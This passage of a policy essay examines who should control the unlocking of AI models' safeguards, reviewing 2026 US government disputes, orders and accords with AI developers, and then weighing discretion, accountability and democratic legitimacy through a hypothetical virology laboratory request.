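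The appeal judges in Washington were more deferential to the government from the start. In April they declined to stay the designation, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed the contained financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military supplies during an active conflict. In September two of the three held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" a product under the statute before them. They said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply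 Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic had challenged the September ruling by mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The designation stands in the meantime. It covers defence work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

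The dispute involved two kinds of restriction. Terms of use are promises by the customer and don't by themselves prevent any use of the model. Refusals trained into the model are safeguards, which the department could not remove without Anthropic's help. The negotiations began with the terms of use, but the September ruling rested largely on the trained refusals. Of all the year's events, this dispute comes closest to a government demanding that a developer unlock a model for the government's own use.

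The dispute also resembles Thor, with the developer in the American role. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the version for official use, once it was running on government systems. But the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A developer that has handed over a system still influences it through the original design and any later updates.

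The ruling complicates joint control because a developer exercises its veto partly by building safeguards, and under this statute a safeguard that blocks something the department considers necessary can justify excluding the developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

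### An order without licensing

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework a developer would be able to

- ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", a class that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) defines with a classified test of hacking ability
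- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to select those partners.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public could still wait longer than 30 days, because developers usually release a model to trusted partners before everyone else.

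The order's provision on selecting partners is the most relevant to custody. It provides for collaboration between the developer and the government but does not specify what happens if they disagree about a proposed partner, so on paper the government can give its view but cannot veto a choice. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It creates no right that anyone, including a refused customer, can enforce against the government.

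The disclaimer only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section of the order. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The June controls

On 12 June the department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic complied by taking both models offline. The controls applied equally to the public version, which had its safeguards in place, and the version for approved users.

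O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its efforts to address the government's concerns had brought "significant progress". Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two models, stayed offline until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

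The less restricted version was released first because the government could examine a short list of known organisations, but not the general public. For those four days, an organisation on the list had Mythos because Anthropic and the government had both agreed to it, so the two effectively had joint control over an unlocked model.

Some experts thought the controls had no good basis. Alex Stamos, a security specialist at Stanford and an executive at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He found no risks in it beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He may have been right about the research he saw, but the government could have had other evidence, and outsiders could not check whether it did.

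Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 at first, whom OpenAI did not name. The company acted at the administration's request, two days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick about the release. But it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", and it expected a wider release within weeks.

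OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, so its rules apparently did not require such a tight limit. However, OpenAI also cited uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the restriction came from the government's request and how much from the company's own caution.

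In July government approval appeared to spread. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak reportedly now required government approval. These programmes give selected users fewer safeguards, so approval of their lists would be joint control over unlocking in the strict sense. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House called participation voluntary. Anthropic's later programme page mentions government reviewers only for its top tier, which may mean the wider approval did not last.

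### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished its review framework by 1 August but did not publish it. On 7 August Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the names of the companies that took part and the government's legal authority. The group sued on 1 September to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) announced on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In mid-September the group narrowed its demands, and the two sides reached an agreement.

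On 30 October the government refused to release anything, "despite an agreement", as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* put it. The government's letter came with an index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index's contents.

- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
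- A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argued that releasing the records could gravely damage national security. It also wanted to protect commercial secrets, because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments among the documents it examined.

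The index suggests that each customer needed two consents, with developers proposing names and officials then clearing them. The earliest message went out the day before OpenAI announced Sol's restricted release and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had finished the document meant to govern the process. The index does not show how many proposed customers officials rejected, or whether any developer went ahead with a customer they had not cleared.

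### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

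The administration and the companies met on 3 December and set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA (2026).

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
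| 31 January 2027 | Hold a first meeting of the board committee on compliance (an aim only) |

The accord covers how companies monitor their models but does not address who may use a less restricted one. An auditor could usefully check a company's approved customers against its logs, but only if the company included that in the scope of the audit.

### Safeguards or access

For custody of an unlocking key, it matters whether officials were deciding who could use a model at all or who could use it with fewer safeguards. Much of the public argument in 2026 treated every government intervention as a decision about access.

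| Event | What the government's decision affected |
|---|---|
| Dispute with the Pentagon | Restrictions on one customer's use, including safeguards trained into the model |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access before release |
| Export controls of 12 June | Access to both versions, whatever their safeguards |
| Return of Mythos 5 on 26 June | Safeguards, because approved users got the less restricted version |
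| First release of GPT-5.6 Sol | Access to a new model |
| Reported approval of Glasswing and Daybreak lists | Safeguards, if the report is correct |
| Review framework of 31 July | Early access, as far as the index shows |
| Accord of 29 September | Neither |

Most of the record is therefore about access. A firm left off the Sol list could keep using OpenAI's older models and would probably get the new one in a few weeks. A firm refused an unlocked model may never get it, because no general release is coming. A short delay for nearly everyone is easier to defend than a lasting refusal for one firm, so approval of access does not show that the same procedure would be acceptable for unlocking.

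### Voluntary, or a licence in practice

The White House has consistently described its arrangements as voluntary cooperation. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston called the June order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The written terms support this description. The order disclaims licensing and sets no penalty for a developer that stays out, and the accord has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as one of the scheme's weaknesses that major developers could decline to take part, leaving gaps in its coverage.

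Critics say the government runs a licensing system without admitting it. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected in June that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law, process or oversight. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) quotes Protect Democracy's lawsuit, which complained of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) also described a de facto licensing system, and pointed out that nobody outside knew which models it covered. Trahan and Protect Democracy oppose the administration, but some business lawyers read the order similarly. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warned that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company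 that stayed out risked national-security scrutiny.

No developer is publicly known to have released a covered model to partners over the government's objection, so the consequences of declining to cooperate are untested. The order is voluntary, but developers know that the Commerce Department can use export controls to force a model offline within days of its release, and they have to consider this when deciding whether to cooperate.

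### What a government can contribute

These points don't justify leaving the decision to the developer alone. A company answers to its owners and customers, but a mistaken approval may harm people with no connection to it, and protecting them is a government's job. The June order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs to newly found flaws. If a new model can find thousands of flaws, somebody has to consider which defenders should get it first, and a developer choosing alone may favour its largest customers.

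A government also knows things that a developer does not. An identity check can confirm that a testing firm is registered and that its director is who she claims to be, but an intelligence agency may know that the firm is a front for a foreign spy service. This is a strong argument for a government veto on particular applicants. It is a weaker argument for a secret veto on whole models, because the developer and independent experts can also measure what a model does.

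A further argument for a government role is that voters elect the government's leaders. In the Pentagon dispute, a private company, Anthropic, was deciding which lawful military uses its product would support. Many people may share its worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but voters did not choose its managers and cannot remove them. Lin, who ruled for the company on nearly everything else, accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. But the argument does not justify everything an administration might do, because voters also elect Congress, which had passed no law on who may use an unlocked model.

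These are good reasons to give a government one of the two vetoes. They are not reasons to let it control both.

### Consent under threat

A second veto protects the public only if its holder can afford to use it. Suppose that the government approves a bad request with probability g and the developer with probability d, and that in a share q of cases the developer gives in to the government for fear of a sanction. The chance that the request succeeds is then

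g × [ q + (1 − q) × d ]

With g and d at 0.05 and no pressure, the result is 0.25%, as in the earlier table. If the developer gives in to pressure half the time, the result rises to 2.6%. If the developer always gives in, the result is 5%, the same as if the government decided alone, and the effective threshold (the number of independent decisions needed) drops from two to one.

A sanction can have this effect even if it is rarely used. Lin found that officials wanted a public example, and such an example is meant for other companies to see. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed of the two lawsuits that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. It is unknown whether this influenced OpenAI in June, and the company had its own reasons for a gradual release.

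Anthropic's example shows that a developer can keep its veto under pressure. It held to both limits, went to court and won half of its case. But it could afford to lose a $200 million contract and pay for two lawsuits. A start-up with one large government customer probably could not, so joint control would protect the public least where the developer is small or depends on federal business.

Pressure can also come from the developer. A department that has built its operations around one supplier's model may approve the supplier's other requests in order to keep the relationship friendly. The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might restrict a model it relied on reflected this kind of dependence, though Lin found little evidence for the particular accusation.

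A statute could make the developer's consent more independent by listing the grounds on which officials may suspend a model or exclude a supplier, and by specifying that refusing to unlock a model is not one of them. Officials could still buy from someone else, like any other customer. Several of the bills and proposals on court orders would add review by a judge before or after a suspension. The government's veto also needs a limit, because if silence counts as refusal, an overworked office can block applicants for months without deciding anything. Requiring a decision with written reasons by a fixed deadline would prevent this. For low-risk security work, silence after the deadline could count as consent.

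### When the approver is also the customer

The US government wants these models for its own use. Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The director of the NSA, which breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, decides which models the framework covers. Officials also kept discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work while the government was defending its designation of Anthropic as a risk. According to O'Brien, Trump has raised the idea of the government owning part of the leading AI companies, which would give it a financial interest in their sales.

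A customer with a veto over other customers has mixed motives. An agency that gets a model 30 days before anyone else can look for flaws to repair or to exploit, and it may prefer that other people's defenders wait for access. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during this period, but the framework is secret, so the public cannot tell what they are.

The conflict is sharpest when the government itself applies to unlock a model. It will nearly always approve its own request, so g in the formula is close to 1. A bad request from the government then succeeds 5% of the time if the developer judges freely, and 52.5% of the time if the developer gives in to pressure half the time. The developer is effectively the only check on the request, and that check is weakened by whatever pressure the government can apply.

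Using separate departments to buy models and to vet other applicants would help only a little, because both would report to the same president, as Clipper's escrow agents did. When the government itself applies, the second consent has to come from outside the executive branch, either from a court or from a panel whose members the president can neither appoint nor dismiss. The developer should also keep its veto.

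## Discretion, accountability and democratic legitimacy

A court or panel that the president can neither appoint nor dismiss is independent of the president, but independence does not settle what rule it must follow (discretion), whom it must answer to (accountability) or what gives it the right to decide (legitimacy). A custodian can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

A hypothetical request helps to distinguish them. A private laboratory that works on defences against biological attack asks to use a model without its virology safeguards for 30 days. It wants to predict which changes in a known virus would defeat an existing treatment, so that it can start developing a replacement. The same predictions could help somebody make the virus untreatable. Success would benefit patients, but a leak could kill people who have never heard of the laboratory.

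### Discretion

In the 1960s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a strong sense of discretion from two weak ones. An official has discretion in the first weak sense if she must use judgement to apply a standard that binds her. Dworkin's example was a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol, when it is hard to tell who they are. She has discretion in the second weak sense if nobody can overrule her, even if the standard is clear. She has strong discretion if the authority above her has set no standard on the point, as when the sergeant may take any five men he likes.

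Custodians who must approve a laboratory's request "if the benefits outweigh the risks" have to use judgement, but a laboratory they refuse can still argue that they weighed the evidence wrongly. Custodians instructed to approve whomever they see fit have strong discretion. A refused laboratory can then complain that they were foolish, biased or dishonest, but not that they misapplied a test, because they were given none.

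Dworkin was mainly interested in the standards that bind judges. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American professor of administrative law, looked at what officials can do in practice. In his 1969 book *Discretionary Justice*, he wrote that officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them a choice between courses of action or inaction. Since only effective limits count, the definition includes choices that a rule forbids but nobody polices. Officials also exercise discretion when they leave a laboratory's application undecided until the laboratory gives up.

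Davis wanted to abolish unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. In *Culp*, a review of the book, Reiss (1970) wrote that Davis relied mainly on rules to confine discretion, openness to structure it, and supervision and review to check it. For the laboratory's request, this could mean the following.

- **Confining** puts some decisions out of the custodians' reach. A law could forbid them to approve any work that makes a virus more contagious, or any applicant without a high-security laboratory.
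- **Structuring** governs how they choose among the decisions still open to them. They could have to publish the factors they weigh, give the laboratory their reasons for a likely refusal and let it reply.
- **Checking** gives somebody else the power to correct them, such as a senior official or a court.

Davis warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". He was writing about officials who enforce a rule against some people and spare others, but lifting a safeguard is also a kind of leniency. If two equally qualified laboratories apply and the custodians approve only one, the custodians may have broken no rule, and the rejected laboratory may never learn that the other applied.

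Reiss, a sociologist, thought many of Davis's proposals reasonable but doubted that rules would do as much as Davis hoped. He pointed out that more detailed rules can increase discretion, because officials can then choose which rule to apply. A forty-page policy on virology with a dozen exceptions might leave the custodians more discretion than a one-page policy would. He guessed that openness protects people best but is also the easiest safeguard to subvert, since a court that sits in public can still settle matters in the judge's chambers. A board could likewise publish full minutes of its meetings but make its real decisions by telephone.

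Davis said that the aim was the optimum amount of control for each power, but Reiss objected that Davis never explained how to find it. The objection is fair, and it matters for custody because a rule strict enough to exclude every careless laboratory would probably also exclude a careful one whose project the drafters had not foreseen.

### Accountability

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a month after approving the laboratory's request, the custodians might have to appear before a parliamentary committee. Its members would ask why the custodians had trusted the laboratory's security and could demand a resignation if the answers were poor.

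Several things that people call accountability fall short of this. If the custodians post their approval on a website, they have been transparent, but nobody has to examine the decision or can insist on an answer. If they consult the laboratory's neighbours beforehand, the neighbours have participated but may have no way to judge the decision afterwards. If a minister simply orders the custodians to refuse a request, the minister controls them but hears no explanation.

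The consequences can be informal. Bovens points out that ombudsmen in many countries can't punish anyone but still obtain redress, and that having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can itself be a penalty. But if the custodians could face no consequences at all, they would be providing information without being accountable.

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A check prevents an action by requiring bodies with different interests to cooperate. Accountability always operates after the fact, though fear of it can deter people beforehand. The American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a means of accountability. On this view, a 3-of-5 threshold is only a check, because the five custodians could restrain one another without having to explain themselves to anyone.

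Bovens is less strict about timing than Grant and Keohane, since he counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a possible consequence. If a committee heard the custodians' reasons and could stop the unlocking before it began, Bovens might call it an accountability forum, while Grant and Keohane might call it a check. The label matters less to a scheme's design than whether the custodians have to explain themselves to someone who can reject their reasons.

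Custodians may have to explain their decisions to several groups. Public bodies commonly answer to elected representatives, courts, auditors, professional peers and groups of affected citizens, which judge conduct by different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. If a virology laboratory asked for a model's safeguards to be lifted, a court would ask whether the custodians had followed the law in handling the request, an auditor would compare the server's logs with the approval, and other virologists would judge the science. An approval could satisfy all three and still anger people who live near the laboratory.

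Grant and Keohane describe two models of who is entitled to judge people with power. On the delegation model, the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power. On the participation model, they answer to those whom their decisions affect. Their example is the World Bank, which is highly accountable by the first standard because its officials answer to the governments that created and fund it, and can lose their posts for offending the most powerful of them. Campaigners who say that the bank answers to nobody are using the second standard, because the poor people affected by its projects have little power over it. A developer's approval team is in a similar position. It answers to managers and, through them, to shareholders, but not to the laboratory's neighbours.

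### Legitimacy

A legitimate decision is one that people have a moral duty to accept even when they dislike it. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) uses the term in roughly this sense, though it is about governments. If the custodians refuse the laboratory's request, they expect the laboratory to accept the decision and not look for a way around the safeguard, and if they approve it, they expect the laboratory's neighbours to live with the risk.

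Scharpf finds two kinds of legitimacy in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have input legitimacy when they express what the members of a community want, and output legitimacy when they serve the community's common interest by solving problems its members could not solve alone. Output legitimacy also requires protection against the abuse of power, such as individual rights and independent courts, so good results alone are not enough.

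For dangerous biology, it is hard to judge custodians by results. If they approve 200 requests that each carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster, they have an 82% chance of seeing no disasters (0.999²⁰⁰). A more careful panel, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per approval, would have a 99.8% chance. After 200 approvals without a disaster, the public would therefore have little idea which kind of panel it had.

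Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third kind, which she calls throughput. This is the quality of the procedure between what people ask for and what they get, including how well it works, whether it is open, who is consulted and whether the decision-makers are accountable. She argues that strong input can sometimes make up for mediocre results, and good results for weak input. A good procedure does not make up for either, because people are unlikely to accept a bad policy, or one they had almost no say in, just because officials followed the steps correctly. But a corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure discredits even a decision with broad support and good results.

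Democratic legitimacy requires authorisation and answerability, so it depends on both input and procedure. Good results alone cannot create it, though they can be a reason to temporarily tolerate a body that lacks it.

A decision-maker can easily have one of these qualities and lack another. Suppose the developer hands the laboratory's request to a retired virologist who has no financial interest in the answer and knows the field better than anyone else in the country. People would have good reason to trust her, but nobody exposed to the risk would have given her the authority to decide. A commissioner appointed for life by the legislature, who could decide in secret and whose decisions could not be appealed to any court, would have that authority, but nobody could make him explain a mistake. A developer's approval team may have to justify its decisions every week, but to people who lose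 money when it refuses a customer.

### The request under four schemes

If the developer decides alone, a small team of its employees reviews the laboratory's application under a policy the company wrote and can change. The team may well include excellent biologists.

The second scheme is a five-member board drawn from the developer, a safety institute, the judiciary, a university and a civil-society group. Any three members can approve the request. We assume that the founding organisations created the board by agreement, without a statute, and wrote its charter themselves.

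Under the third scheme, a statute gives the decision to a public institute. The statute sets out what an applicant must prove, requires written reasons, lets a refused applicant appeal to a court, and specifies the grounds for dismissing the director. This institute is hypothetical, like the laboratory, because the existing institutes have no such power over individual users.

In the last scheme, the developer and the executive must both consent, and they follow a rule the government will not publish. This resembles the American review framework of 2026, though as far as outsiders can tell, that framework concerned early access to models.

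| | Developer alone | 3-of-5 board | Institute under statute | Developer and executive jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the decider? | The company's owners | Five organisations, each for its own member | The legislature | The company's owners, and voters through the elected government |
| What rule binds it? | Its own policy, which it can change | A charter that the founders wrote | Criteria in a published law | A rule that outsiders cannot read |
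| Who learns of the decision? | The laboratory | The laboratory and the five members | The laboratory at once, legislators and the public later | The laboratory and a few officials |
| Who can contest it? | The laboratory, by applying again | The laboratory, by applying again | The laboratory, in court | In practice, nobody |
| Who can be removed for a bad decision? | Staff, by managers | Members, each by a different organisation | The director, on grounds listed in the law | Officials, by the government; the government, by voters |

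No law has given the board power over the laboratory, so it has little public authority, even though a judge and a public official sit on it. The judge brings her experience and her habit of fairness but no jurisdiction, and the institute's official has no statutory power to bring.

The civil-society member may speak for patients or for people who live near laboratories, but they probably did not choose her. Grant and Keohane observe that campaigning organisations mostly acquire their influence without anyone delegating it to them, and that World Bank officials regard these organisations as the ones that answer to nobody. She could still be the most useful person on the board if she questions what the specialists take for granted. That would be a reason to value her judgement regardless of whom she represents.

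A legislature could change this cell of the table by establishing the board itself. The same five people, using the same threshold, would then have a public mandate, even if their decisions did not change.

**Removal of the board.** Suppose the members from the developer, the institute and the university approve the request, the judge and the civil-society member vote against it, and the laboratory's results leak. No one can remove the majority that made the mistake, because each of the three has a different employer. The company may be satisfied with its member, the minister may want to replace the institute's, and the university may treat the vote as a matter of academic freedom.

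Bovens calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands, and describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or every member equally, or each member according to what they did. Blaming the organisation is easy, but dissolving the board would also punish the two who were right. Blaming the chair works only if the chair had power over the others. Bovens thinks equal blame can suit small collegiate bodies such as cabinets, but cabinet ministers can resign if they disagree, and they usually defend decisions together. Judging each member separately is the fairest approach, but it requires a record of who approved and why, which a threshold signature doesn't provide.

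Davis would have expected a board to need less correction. He thought a jury of twelve was better than a jury of one because jurors check one another's weaknesses and emotions. Reiss replied that, as far as he knew, research on small groups had not confirmed this.

The developer can remove a bad decision-maker faster than anyone else in the table. On the day the leak becomes known, a manager can reassign the reviewer who approved the laboratory, while the institute's director may be entitled to a hearing first. The developer would rank first if accountability meant only swift consequences.

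But the manager decides what counts as a bad decision. A leak that made headlines would certainly count. The manager might never learn of a wrongful refusal that deprived patients of a treatment, and if an approval exposed the neighbours to needless risk but caused no harm, the manager would see only a satisfied customer. Market pressure and the fear of scandal often do make the developer more careful, but only about mistakes that become public or expensive.

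**Authorisation and removal under joint control.** Voters can remove an elected government, so joint control looks more democratic than control by an unelected board. In Scharpf's terms, the government's half of the decision has real input legitimacy. The weakness comes earlier in Bovens's sequence. Voters hold the most severe sanction in the table, but they don't know that the laboratory applied, what test officials used or whether officials followed it.

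An election is also a blunt way to judge one laboratory's request, because it decides hundreds of other matters too. Legislators could judge it better. Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that receives an explanation, but the forum need not be the general public. A legislative committee with security clearance could read the unpublished rule, examine the decision on the laboratory and cut the programme's budget if officials had ignored their own criteria. The public would have to trust the committee, but it could at least vote the members out, and it would know that someone outside the executive was reviewing the programme's decisions.

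A statute could still leave the institute wide discretion. If the law told it to approve requests "in the public interest", the director would make most of the important choices, as a judge would under such a law. A developer that followed a precise policy outsiders could check might have less discretion than the institute in Dworkin's weak sense. It would still have more discretion in another respect, because it could change the policy at any time.

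The director would also have to rely on her own virologists. Reiss notes that professionals expect to judge each case themselves and answer only to their peers, while bureaucracies expect their staff to apply rules. The director might make a worse decision by overruling her virologists, but if she always deferred to them, they would be the real decision-makers, even though the statute did not mention them and no legislator could question them directly.

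**Contesting the institute's decision.** The laboratory can appeal against a refusal, but the table lists nobody who can appeal against an approval. A legislature could give that right to local authorities or to an advocate like the one proposed for court hearings. They would need to know about the request in time to appeal, but a biodefence laboratory has good reason to keep its planned work secret. One compromise would be to inform the advocate before the 30 days begin and the public after they end. The advocate could then contest the approval before the work started, and the public could later judge how well she had done her job.

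### When the government is the applicant

Suppose the laboratory belongs to the defence ministry. The government is entitled to prepare for a biological attack, and voters may have elected it partly to do so, but the applicant now has power over some of the people who would decide on its request.

If the developer alone decides whether to lift the safeguards, a private company becomes the check on a public programme. The company has no mandate from voters, but its staff do not report to the defence minister, so they can ask questions that a subordinate might avoid. One company's refusal would be easier to accept if it came with reasons that a legislative committee could read.

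The board member from the safety institute works for the same government as the applicant. If that member always supports the government, a bad request needs only two of the other four votes. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, this raises its chance of approval from 0.12% to 1.4%, about a twelvefold increase.

If the institute's member stands aside and the board still requires three approvals, a bad request passes only 0.05% of the time. However, a justified request passes 47.5% of the time, down from 68.3%, because an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against. A substitute from outside the government would restore the original odds. The charter should name the substitute in advance, since the remaining members could otherwise influence the result by choosing the substitute themselves.

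This request tests the institute's statute more severely than any private one. If the director reports to a minister who sits in the cabinet with the defence minister, a rule against instructions in individual cases protects her only when she can safely reveal a breach. The law could avoid the problem by sending all government applications to a court.

Joint control is weakened most, because Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between two parties, and here the government would be explaining its request to itself. The developer might ask for a justification, but it may also depend on the ministry for contracts. Voters still chose the government, so authorisation is as strong as before, but it can do little alone. Schmidt's point about procedure also applies fully. If people learn that the government has been approving its own requests under a secret rule, they may come to doubt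 even the requests they would have supported.

### When the people at risk live abroad

If the private laboratory were ten kilometres from a border, with the nearest large city on the other side, most of the people a leak would reach first could not vote for the legislature that wrote the statute or question that country's ministers. They might have no right to appear in its courts either.

Scharpf describes this as a loss of congruence between the people who govern and the people their decisions affect. In his economic example, German interest rates could cost jobs in France, where nobody had voted for the policy and a majority would probably have opposed it. Similarly, the institute's decision may be fully legitimate for the laboratory's own country but have no democratic basis in the city.

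Political theorists have proposed two principles for deciding who should have a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whom a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone whom it binds. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the appeal of the first to a basic intuition about what democracy is for, that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

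It is hard to say whom the 30-day permission affects. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers people whom a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. If only actual effects count, nobody can list the affected people until the work is over, and if nothing leaks, the city never had a claim to a say. If probable effects count, a small risk of a leak may give nobody a claim, however harmful the leak would be. If possible effects count, the list includes everyone on earth, since an untreatable virus could spread anywhere.

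*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends the political theorist Robert Goodin's expansive reading of the all-affected principle as the only coherent one. It adds that, on this reading, the principle can no longer serve its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of a democratic community. A principle that requires eight billion people to consent before a laboratory can use a model is of no practical help to a custodian.

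The all-subjected principle has the opposite fault in this case. Being subjected to a decision can mean being coerced or being given binding commands. The approval does neither to the people in the city, so the principle gives them no say. The approval doesn't command the laboratory's neighbours at home either, but they are subject to the statute under which the institute acted, and they helped to elect the legislature that passed it. Neighbours on both sides of the border therefore bear the same risk from the particular decision, but only those at home had a part, through their legislature, in making the general rule.

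*Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that no general principle can settle such cases. It separates who should decide from how they should decide and what the right decision is. Candidates for a university post care more than anyone about the appointment, but it would be absurd to let them vote on it. The chapter suggests that the all-affected principle often works better as a guide to how people should decide than to who should decide, because decision-makers can owe consideration to people who have no vote. On this view, the custodians would have to give a death abroad the same weight as one at home, and show this in their written reasons.

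Custodians could easily promise to consider the people in the city without giving them a vote, and those people would have little recourse if the custodians neglected them. *Defining the demos* (2012) offers another approach, which focuses on what decision-makers may do instead of who they are. The two countries could agree on minimum standards of containment and information security for any laboratory near their border. A keyholder in either country would have no right to approve a laboratory that fell short. The people in the city would still have no part in individual decisions, but their government would have helped to set the limits.

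This changes how the four schemes compare. At home, the institute under statute had the clearest authority and the best arrangements for contesting a decision, but those strengths can work against people abroad. Grant and Keohane warn that stronger democratic accountability within a country can harm people outside it, because politicians answer to their own voters. A country may gain the jobs and the new treatment while part of the risk falls on people who can't vote out its legislature. The developer, with customers in both countries, might care more about the city's opinion of it, but only if the city knew what was happening.

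The board could reserve a seat for a member from the neighbouring country. Under a 3-of-5 rule that member, like a judge with one share, could not stop an approval alone. A veto would let her do so, but it would also let another government block research for reasons unrelated to safety. For cases in which no global public exists to hold anyone to account, Grant and Keohane suggest more modest forms of participation, such as notice of a decision and a chance to comment. The custodians could notify the neighbouring country's health agency in confidence before the 30 days began, and answer its objections in writing.

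The agency might not object. If the virus is already circulating in the city, its residents could need the replacement treatment more than anyone in the laboratory's own country, and a refusal would harm them and give them no more say than an approval would.

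## Does spreading custody add legitimacy or only spread discretion?

A board that writes its own charter has no more public authority than the company whose decisions it takes over. A sceptic can say the same of every plan that shares an unlocking key among bodies the public did not choose.

1. A decision about safeguards that affects the public is democratically legitimate only if the public has authorised the people who make it and can hold them to account.
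2. The public has not authorised the proposed custodians and has no means of holding them to account.
3. Combining the vetoes of several unaccountable bodies does not make any of them accountable.

Spreading custody therefore adds no democratic legitimacy. It only gives discretion to more people.

Selling a house illustrates the reasoning. If a stranger has no right to sell your house, five strangers don't gain that right by voting three to two. Five may get a better price than one would, and may notice that the buyer is a crook, but only you can give them the right to sell.

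### Many hands

Sharing a decision can make it harder to find out who went wrong. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and it strengthens the sceptic's case.

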